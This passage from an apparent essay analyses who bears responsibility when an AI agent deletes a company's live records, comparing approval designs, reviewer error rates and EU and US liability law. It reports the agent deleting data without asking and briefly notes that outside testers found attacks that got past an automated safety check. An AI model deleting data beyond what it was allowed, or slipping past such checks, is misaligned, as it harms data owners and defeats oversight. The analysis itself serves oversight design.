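The framework developers and the model provider are harder to assess. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the developers might be at fault for giving the agent unrestricted access to the computer's command line, but elsewhere they list this access among the choices made for their own project. If it was the project's choice, it counts against whoever set up the agents. To judge whether the provider's training made a difference, we need to know what a differently trained model would have done. Shah's software allows this kind of test because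 it can replace the model partway through a run. The published chat log scores perfectly on attribution completeness because it lets us trace the reset from Ash to the requester, but it contains only what this model did on one occasion.

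## What follows for the design of oversight

A deployer that configures an AI agent also decides who will be able to stop it, and therefore who will be responsible if nobody does. The theories can help with that decision as well as with investigating accidents. Suppose the agent in the running case behaves like a loaded die and cannot bear responsibility, and the deployer is choosing among four approval designs.

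### Four approval designs

Under the first design, the agent deletes files without asking. Under the second, the user must approve each deletion. The other two designs add a colleague, who reviews each request without seeing the user's answer. In one, the deletion goes ahead unless both people object, and in the other, either person can stop it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for a coding agent that allow a rough estimate of the errors. Paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users in real sessions reject 3% of permission requests. Nearly all real requests are presumably safe, so 3% is roughly the rate at which users reject safe ones. The estimate assumes that each reviewer stops 13.6% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones, and that the two reviewers err independently.

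| Design | Counterfactually responsible for a loss | Each reviewer's degree of responsibility if all approved | Reviews per request | Dangerous requests that get through | Safe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nobody | – | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| One reviewer | The reviewer | 1 | 1 | 86.4% | 3% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | Nobody | 1/2 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop it | Both | 1 | 2 | 74.6% | 5.9% |

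If the aim is to protect the records, letting a deletion proceed unless both reviewers object is worse than having one reviewer. It takes twice the work and lets more dangerous deletions through. It also creates a structural gap, because neither reviewer alone could have stopped the agent. A company adopts this design whenever it sends requests to a shared queue in which one person's approval is enough.

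Letting either reviewer stop the agent prevents the most losses, but it also diffuses responsibility, and each reviewer may rely on the other. If sharing the job cut each reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous request from 13.6% to below about 7%, the pair would stop fewer dangerous requests than one person working alone. If each reviewer's chance stays at 13.6%, the second reviewer stops another 11.8% of dangerous requests. When a loss costs $600,000 and a review costs $1 in reviewer time, the second review pays for itself if more than about one request in 70,000 is dangerous, ignoring the safe work that the second reviewer wrongly stops.

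Asking the reviewers in turn saves time, mostly in the less protective design, where both must object to stop the agent. The second reviewer then only needs to look when the first objects, so each request takes about 1.03 reviews on average. If either reviewer can stop the agent, the second must look whenever the first approves, and the average is 1.97. Asking in turn also narrows the responsibility gap when both must object. A second reviewer who knows that the first has objected can stop the deletion, and so is responsible for letting it through, but when the first reviewer approves, still nobody is responsible.

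A company might instead send disagreements between the two reviewers to a manager. Naumov and Tao analyse a similar arrangement, a two-member Senate in which the Vice President breaks ties. The Vice President is responsible for the result when the senators disagree, but nobody is when they agree. Escalation therefore leaves nobody responsible when both reviewers overlook the danger.

The deployer is not counterfactually responsible under any of the four designs, but it is responsible for the gap if it chose a design with no approval or one that required both reviewers to object.

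These verdicts reverse if the harm comes from stopping the agent. Suppose the agent wants to call an ambulance. If either reviewer can stop the call, neither can guarantee that it goes ahead, so nobody is responsible when they wrongly block it. If both must object to stop it, each could have let the call through, so both are responsible. A deployer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a design.

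### Knowing when to refuse

A reviewer who cannot tell dangerous requests from safe ones cannot use their veto well. Such a reviewer still meets Naumov and Tao's requirement that a responsible party must have known how to prevent the outcome, because anyone can keep the records safe by rejecting every request, though doing so would make the agent useless.

We can repair this by counting unfinished work as a bad outcome too. The outcome is then good only if the old files are gone and the live records remain. A reviewer who sees only an unfamiliar folder name knows no strategy that guarantees this, like Bob choosing between two straws. For the veto to count, the request has to include what the reviewer needs to know, such as whether the folder belongs to a live system and whether a backup exists.

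Without this repair, responsibility falls mostly on the last human in the chain. The developer and the deployer act early and usually cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong later, while the last human to see a request can refuse it. The public and the press often assign blame the same way. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; in Elish's version, the nearest human takes the blame and the technology is protected.

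One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Yet managers had known about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

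Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. They could have prevented the meltdown by leaving the pumps on, but their instruments indicated that they should turn them off. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding humans to chains of AI agents "merely to absorb liability". A deployer can test for this by asking whether a careful person could have recognised the danger from what each reviewer would have seen at the time of approval.

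### How often people review, and how well

People let agents act without review more often as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they still watch it. But interrupting helps only if the harm happens slowly, unlike the deletion at PocketOS.

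In the same study, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures come from customers' own agents and rely on a model's classification of each action. Some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 rejected the command. An automated check, which uses a model to screen each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053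 commands.

The human testers rejected only six commands that the automated check had allowed. If either could stop the agent, they would have caught 943 commands, raising the success rate from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. If both had to object, the success rate would have been 13%.

Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, whereas the testers caught 13.6% overall. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Two reviewers may therefore add less protection than the table of designs shows, because its figures hold only if their mistakes are independent. People might take more care with their own data than the testers did with projects that weren't theirs, though the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect a large difference.

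### Fewer requests and narrower permissions

Reviewers also tire. Early in a session, the testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they rejected only about 5%. Two tired reviewers who can each stop the agent would catch just under 10%, fewer than one fresh reviewer. Reducing the number of requests is therefore usually better than adding a reviewer. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine steps through and demanding more effort, such as a written justification, when stakes or uncertainty are high.

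Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to keep under review. They made up only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of autonomy. If the same share held elsewhere, a deployer that required approval only for irreversible actions would send its reviewers one request for every 125 they would see if every action needed approval. But even fresh reviewers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands, so approval cannot be the main defence.

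Limits on what the agent can do don't depend on anyone paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions needed for it, and that access to sensitive systems should end when the task does. If the deployer in the running case gives the agent read-only access to live records, neither the agent's behaviour nor the user's habits can cause the loss. The deployer can guarantee this alone, but could not do so by switching on approvals.

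Restricting access changes who is responsible as well as how safe the records are. A deployer that could have restricted access and did not is counterfactually responsible for the loss. On the view that control brings responsibility, it is also responsible for not using its control. That seems right, since the deployer knows which systems are live and the user may not. The drawback of restricting access is that somebody else must delete live records when there is a good reason to.

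### Long chains: accept liability or ask again

A person who starts a long chain of AI agents cannot reasonably inspect every link. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, by default, liability follows the contracts. If agent A hires B, B hires C and C makes a mistake, A claims compensation from B and B claims it from C, but each can recover only as much as the other party can pay.

They therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, without passing any of it on, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. If the agent accepts liability, the user has one party to claim from, however many sub-agents follow.

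Asking the human again helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose that each agent in a chain of twelve has a 95% chance of passing on the task as intended, and that later agents never correct an earlier mistake. Without human review, the task reaches the end of the chain as intended 54% of the time. If a human reviews it after the fourth and eighth links and corrects every mistake, this rises to 81%. If the human notices and corrects only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands, it rises to 59%.

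People may do better when they review a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan, but they show that users read plans. A firebreak is therefore likely to work better if it shows what the chain has done so far and what it will do next than if it requests approval for a single command.

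Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, gives conditions that such a request should meet. Users need clear limits on what an agent may do, such as a spending cap, and must be able to work out which actions it took and under what authority. They must also be able to withdraw that authority. Mateescu adds that people should stay practised enough to judge the work, which is hard under any design that asks them to step in only rarely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving humans tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep their skills.

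### Can an agent without assets accept liability?

An AI agent that accepts liability has no assets of its own to pay with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it deposit a stake with a neutral holder before starting work. The party that delegated the task could then challenge the result within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum. If automatic checks could not settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide whether the agent loses its stake.

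The main difficulty is the size of the stake. In the running case, a stake of $10,000 would leave $590,000 of a $600,000 loss uncovered, while a full stake would tie up $600,000 for every job in progress. Insurance, which Tomašev and colleagues also recommend, would spread the cost over many jobs. If the agent causes such a loss in one job out of 100, an insurer has to charge at least $6,000 per job. Nobody would pay that to have old files cleared out, so the agent would have to stop and ask, or its developer would have to make it safer. Insurance has the advantage of creating this pressure even if nobody can agree whose fault a particular loss was, because the premium depends on the risk.

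A company may also fail to notice that records are missing until the period for challenges has ended. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, a mistake discovered after that still damages the agent's reputation. But a bad reputation hurts only the people who earn money from the agent, and they may be able to replace it with another agent under a new name.

In all these arrangements, a person or company supplies the money. An agent accepts liability only in the sense that its owner has authorized it to commit the owner's funds. A firebreak therefore has to include a check that the funds exist and will cover the loss. Otherwise an owner could run its agents through a subsidiary with no assets, and the promise to pay would be worthless.

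### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties for high-risk systems, which probably do not include an agent that tidies a company's files. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override the system or stop it safely.

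The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that hands approvals to an untrained employee and blames them for a loss would have trouble showing that it met this duty. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

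Neither article applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

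Article 14 gives an example of the design in which either reviewer can block an action. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, at least two competent people must each verify and confirm it. So either can prevent a wrongful stop or refusal, and both are counterfactually responsible if they confirm a false match. The law may waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The exception therefore weakens the safeguard in the areas where a false match may do the most damage.

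Article 14 also leaves two problems unsolved. First, it lets the provider build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or both. If the safeguards work only when both companies do their part, the law can reproduce the structural gap in the running case. Second, the article requires that reviewers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness is a weak remedy for the failures in Anthropic's experiment, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A regulator could reasonably ask deployers to measure how many they catch by inserting harmless fake requests.

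### When a clear culprit makes things worse

A design that makes somebody responsible for every loss can be less safe than one that doesn't. With one human reviewer, somebody is clearly responsible for each loss, but 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have gone ahead. The automated check alone would have let through 11%, though no human could have stopped those commands at the time. A deployer that insisted on having a human to hold responsible would therefore have let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands.

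Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Still, it gives no sign that requiring people to approve each action made them careful enough to offset their mistakes.

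Reviewers might try harder if they had to pay for losses, but they could also protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar. Nor would more effort help them recognise a danger that the request doesn't reveal. The incentive is more useful for someone who can change the system.

A company can use an automated check and still make somebody responsible for it. The deployer decides which check to use and what access the agent has, and the developer can measure how often the check fails. Outside testers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past Anthropic's check, and Anthropic used them to reduce the check's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. No individual user could have done this. A person responsible for the failure rate can be at fault for leaving it too high even if nobody could have stopped a particular deletion.

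The safer design reduces users' control. Anthropic made the automated check the default for many customers in August 2026, though it left existing users' chosen settings in place. Mateescu objects to agents getting authority from default settings instead of a deliberate choice by the user. A lower failure rate does not answer that objection, but a clear explanation and an easy way to change the setting would partly answer it.

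Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is a sensible extra precaution, because even a small improvement matters when a mistake could destroy a company's data. But it puts the user back at the end of the chain in the cases where the losses are largest, and in the experiment human review added only six catches in 1,053. A deployer that follows this advice should also restrict access and keep backups, and should not treat the user's approval as proof that the user was at fault.

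## What follows for liability

A customer who lost money when the records disappeared can sue several people and companies, but not the AI agent, which is not a legal person. The court will apply rules much older than AI, each of which resembles one of the formal notions. The differences between the rules and these notions help predict which losses nobody will have to pay for.

### Six legal rules and their formal counterparts

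| Legal rule | Closest formal notion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factual causation | But-for cause | The answer is yes or no, without degrees |
| Negligence | Blameworthiness | Requires actual harm and a legal duty of care |
| Vicarious liability | Adding an agent's share to its owner's | The one who acted must be a legal person |
| Strict product liability | Causal responsibility, whatever the party knew | The product must have a defect |
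| Joint and several liability | Diffusion | The claimant can collect the full sum only once |
| Proportionate liability | Shapley shares | The court weighs fault as well as contribution |

The but-for test excuses both the deployer and the user in the running case. If the agent is a chooser, the test excuses the developer too, and the customer has nobody to sue. The customer would then depend on an exception that courts commonly make when either of two causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. This exception gives much the same result as the NESS test.

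For negligence, Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947. A party breaches its duty of care if

B < PL

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. More exactly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. The deployer in an earlier example put the chance of a loss at 0.2 with approvals off and 0.1 with approvals on. If the loss is $100,000, approvals are worth $10,000 to the potential victims, and a deployer that could have had them for less was negligent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness uses the same quantities but gives a number instead of a verdict.

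Like that measure, the formula assigns no responsibility to a deployer whose users approve everything. The customer's lawyer must then name a precaution that would have prevented the harm, such as read-only access to live records.

Vicarious liability follows the maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that American law adds the employee's entire share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case from 2021, the jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added these shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania makes one defendant liable for all the damages. If a court treated the agent in the running case as the deployer's employee, the deployer would bear its own Shapley share of 1/6 and the agent's 2/3,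 or $83,333 of a $100,000 loss.

The obstacle is that legal agency requires two legal persons who both consent to it, as Mukherjee and Chang point out. A deployer that employs the human user may still be vicariously liable for them. In Roman law, a slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund that the master provided, the *peculium*. If the master had ordered the transaction, creditors could claim the full amount from him. Otherwise they could claim only up to the value of the fund. A stake that an owner deposits for an AI agent would work similarly, and it too may be far too small to cover the claims.

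### Who pays a bill of $100,000?

Suppose the customer's loss is $100,000, and a court finds the developer, the deployer and the user all at fault, with shares equal to their Shapley shares on the mechanism reading (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6). Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can then claim from the others.

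If all three have money, the result is the same in the end. The table shows what happens otherwise, to the nearest dollar.

| Who cannot pay | Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either | $66,667 | $16,667 | $16,667 | $100,000 |
| User | Proportionate | $66,667 | $16,667 | – | $83,333 |
| User | Joint and several | $80,000 | $20,000 | – | $100,000 |
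| Developer | Proportionate | – | $16,667 | $16,667 | $33,333 |
| Developer | Joint and several | – | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer and user | Proportionate | – | $16,667 | – | $16,667 |
| Developer and user | Joint and several | – | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |

The rows for joint and several liability assume that the solvent parties divide a missing share in proportion to their own. A California court did this in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), where shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. Nguyen and colleagues found this approach much more common in modern American law than splitting the missing share equally.

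Many US states have a compromise under which a defendant owes the whole sum only above some level of fault, most often 50% or 51%. With such a threshold, a small difference in a model can greatly change what a defendant owes. If the agent is treated as a loaded die, the developer's share is 2e/3, where e is the probability that safety training would have stopped the attempt. The developer reaches 51% only if e is at least 0.765. It would therefore owe $50,000 if e is estimated at 0.75 and the full $100,000 if e is estimated at 0.78, although rerunning the agent may not give an estimate precise enough to distinguish the two.

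### The EU's strict liability for software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it does not yet apply to any product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

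Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release.

American law is less settled. Mukherjee and Chang report that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed because it concerned the chatbot's design and not just its words. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this exception will extend to purely functional agents.

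The claimant in a European case must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive supplies several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect.
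- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The first gives companies a reason to disclose the logs they have but not to keep logs in the first place, because they cannot disclose records that do not exist. If a company kept no logs, the claimant would have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

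If a company builds a coding agent on another company's model, it is the manufacturer of the product, and the other company is likely to be the manufacturer of a component. When a defect in the model makes the agent defective, both companies are jointly and severally liable, and neither can limit its liability towards the injured person by contract.

A third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes either, although fault on the injured person's part can. This rule differs sharply from the Shapley value. Even if deployers and users neglected every safeguard they had, the manufacturer of a defective agent would still owe the victim full compensation. The rule is sensible for victims, who would otherwise have to find and sue each careless party. It also makes modelling the chain correctly less important.

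The directive makes it easier to hold the developer liable than the deployer. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Unless a product safety rule sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a hazard. Turning off an approval step with a switch that the manufacturer provided hardly qualifies.

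A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That leaves a smaller version of Matthias's responsibility gap. However, if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from a missing safety update, the manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release.

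None of this helps the company in the running case, because only natural persons can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally. An individual customer probably has no claim for the lost records either, because the company kept them for business. If the agent had worked for a photo-storage service and deleted someone's family pictures, that person could claim. Everyone else can turn to national contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

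### California and the defence that the AI did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the ruling.

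California bars this kind of defence by statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", under section 1714.46 as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

Stit logic would let defendants use the chooser reading to excuse themselves, but the statute prevents this. The statute changes nothing under the causal theory, under which the deployer and the user never had this excuse.

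The statute does not impose strict liability, and it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The enacted text seems to leave much of that argument available. A developer can no longer say "the agent decided to delete the records" but can still say "no reasonable developer would have expected this deletion". The distinction is fair because only the second statement is about the developer's conduct. The structural gap also remains, since the deployer can offer evidence that the user would have approved the deletion anyway.

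The committee thought the bill removed only a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that was unlikely to succeed. The law may therefore have little practical effect for now, but it could become more useful if agents begin to do things that no one can trace to a particular human choice.

### Colorado's division by relative fault

Colorado's governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

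Its liability section covers only claims of unlawful discrimination, for instance when an automated tool influences who gets a job, a loan or a home. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a hiring tool leads to unlawful rejections with damages of $100,000, and the court finds the developer 60% and the deployer 40% at fault, the developer owes $60,000 and the deployer $40,000. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so the rejected applicants must rely on existing discrimination law.

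A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the deployer used a CV-sorting tool to set salaries, against its documentation, the developer would owe nothing under this section. This limit settles in advance which options count, a question that the theory of counterfactual responsibility leaves to the modeller, and it gives the developer much of the control over the answer. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that developers will define intended uses more clearly in their contracts. The words "marketed" and "advertised" provide some protection, because a developer can be liable for uses that it advertised but did not document.

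The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. In the hiring example, a developer with more bargaining power could not make the deployer pay the developer's $60,000. Both can still buy insurance. As an exception, a developer that met its documentation duties may be indemnified against uses it did not intend. This ban is stronger than the EU's rule, which protects the injured person from such contracts but mostly lets companies decide among themselves who pays.

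Under the law's text, the section creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. Dupree and Bates (2026) read it that way in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, but Goodwin reads it more broadly, as ruling out such liability. Where existing law doesn't provide for joint and several liability, applicants would lose $60,000 if the developer went bankrupt.

| Law | What it closes | What it leaves open |
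|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The moral-agency gap for defective products, and some gaps in evidence | Lost business data, undiscoverable defects, and careless deployers and users |
| California's AB 316 | The defence that the AI agent made its own choice | Harm that no defendant could foresee, and the structural gap |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Contracts that pass one company's liability to the other | Everything except discrimination, and shares that a party cannot pay |

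### What jurors do with the AI's share

In an American trial, the jury usually decides what percentage of the fault each party bears, and the AI system is not listed on the verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame instead. Their November 2026 experiment had 199 US participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who each judged two of four stories in three phases. First they divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Then they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them.

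In a story close to the running case, a shop owner shares a server with a restaurant owner, and neither labels the files or makes backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old order data without asking. Most of the data is the shop's, and losing it costs the shop $100,000.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check for both of their stories, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants assigned the AI some fault in 37% of answers about the server story, but in under 10% of answers about a story where the victim ignored the AI's sound advice.

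In 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user once the AI was off the list, instead of all of it going to the deployer. Three participants who judged a story about a leaked manuscript show the range. All three first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The last two columns show what the victim would recover from the deployer if the user had no money.

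| Participant | Victim, deployer and user afterwards | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the deployer, which also developed the AI in these stories, should take the AI's whole share. Vicarious liability would give the same result, as does adding up Shapley shares by owner. P099 instead scaled up everyone's share in proportion, as courts do when a defendant is bankrupt. If proportional scaling is the standard, blame moved to the victim or the user in only 26 of 95 answers (27%), including P033's.

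In the running case, where the agent has a 2/3 share and the two humans have 1/6 each, the choice between these standards can triple what the user owes. If the deployer takes the agent's share, the user owes $16,667. If the two humans split the agent's share in proportion to their own, the user owes $50,000. The Shapley value also gives $50,000 if we treat the agent's attempt as a fixed fact.

That agreement depends on the deployer and the user having symmetrical positions. Suppose a deletion causes a loss if either the deployer was careless or the user and the customer both were, and that all three were in fact careless. With the agent as a party, the Shapley shares are 7/12 for the agent, 3/12 for the deployer and 1/12 each for the user and the customer. Scaling up the last three shares to total 100% gives the deployer 60%, while recalculating the Shapley value without the agent gives the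 deployer 67%. A juror who followed the formal theory would therefore move blame towards the deployer in this case, the opposite of what P033 did.

P033's answer is hard to justify formally. The victim did nothing more in the second phase than in the first, yet their share rose from 10% to 25%. Some of this shift may just be people changing their minds, since no control group answered again with the AI still on the list. The participants also judged from a short description, without lawyers or other jurors to challenge them.

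In the third phase, most participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as the one that makes a defendant with 51% of the fault liable for the whole sum. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether people would adjust their findings to get the victim paid. Few did. Ten of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without a threshold. One participant who crossed it raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming, though the story did not say so, that the deployer had led the user to believe the data would be safe.

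From these results, Nguyen and colleagues argue for joint and several liability among deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for pollution. As the table shows, P033's victim would then recover $75,000 instead of $30,000, but would still lose $15,000 because the victim's own share rose. The finding that jurors won't exploit the rule is less secure than the finding about blame, since for the 51% threshold the data are compatible with an effect of up to 15 percentage points.

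### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to get from an AI agent's behaviour to the fault of the people behind it. Courts would not treat the agent as a person. They would examine three of its features as evidence about the humans:

- **Goal-directedness**, such as what its training rewarded, is evidence of intent.
- **Predictive processing**, such as risk warnings in its own logs, is evidence of what its makers could foresee.
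- **Safety architecture**, such as filters and approval steps, is evidence of how much care they took.

The court then draws a graph of people, companies and AI agents, with arrows for who influenced whom. Each arrow gets a weight, for example heavy, moderate or light, based on the three features. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches sub-agents that copy protected material. The developer had rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, the logs had contained warnings of infringement, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, so the developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.

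In the running case, the method would direct a court to the right documents, those that show whether the developer's tests had revealed bad deletions and why the deployer had left approvals off. It also treats the agent's act as a result of the risk its makers created, not as a free choice that breaks the causal chain, which fits the loaded die well.

Using an agent's own predictions as evidence needs more care. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that a system was real, while separate copies of the model recognised it. If a court looked only at the incident logs, a developer would seem less at fault if its agent was worse at recognising danger. Mukherjee and Chang refer to the agent's "known or knowable" predictive capabilities, so a court could instead use answers from separate copies of the agent.

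Mukherjee and Chang say that their proposal leaves factual causation and damages to other tests, so it doesn't replace a causal model. They also leave the weights on the arrows to the judge or jury. Even if two arrows both have large weights, a court can't tell from them whether to divide $100,000 equally or what to do if one party is bankrupt. Operational Agency is better seen as a guide to evidence of fault, and a court would have to combine it with some other rule for dividing damages.

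### Should courts use formal attribution?

The experiment gives one reason to use a formula. Participants were fairly good at ranking parties by fault but poor at deciding how much fault each should bear. When they judged that one party had more of the features that make someone blameworthy, such as a duty to prevent the harm, they gave it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. When they judged that two parties had the same features, they gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs. A formula would treat like cases alike, and wouldn't move an absent machine's share to the victim. But two parties can both have had a duty and differ in how badly they neglected it, and yes-or-no variables don't record that difference.

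One objection is that the parties will dispute the model. For the same conduct, the deployer in the running case could owe from $16,667 to $83,333, depending on how the model treats the agent. A formula that can produce both figures should not decide the case by itself. But juries make similar assumptions without stating them, as the participant who arrived at 51% did. If a model is written down, the other side can at least object to a specific line.

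Liability law also has aims that no theory of responsibility captures. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should bear the risk of injury partly because they can insure against it and spread the cost among the public. This reasoning supports making a developer pay even when its Shapley share is small. It applies well to large AI companies but less well to small developers, who may find insurance expensive. A legislature can decide better than a jury which developers should bear this risk, which is a reason to put such aims into a general rule like the EU's rather than into the percentages for one accident.

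Parties who cannot pay raise a similar problem. American courts generally treat a defendant's wealth as irrelevant to fault, as do the formal theories, so a separate rule must determine who bears the unpaid share. If the user is an individual with no savings, the choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability may cost the customer more than any error in the user's percentage of fault.

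Formal attribution is therefore most useful to courts for causation, where the but-for test gives a plainly wrong answer about the deployer and the user, and for identifying what the parties disagree about. Suppose the developer argues that its agent would have attempted the deletion regardless of its training, while the deployer argues that proper training would have prevented it. On the loaded-die model, both claims are about e. A judge could order reruns of the agent with and without the training, and the parties could then argue about a measurement instead of about whether the agent made a choice.
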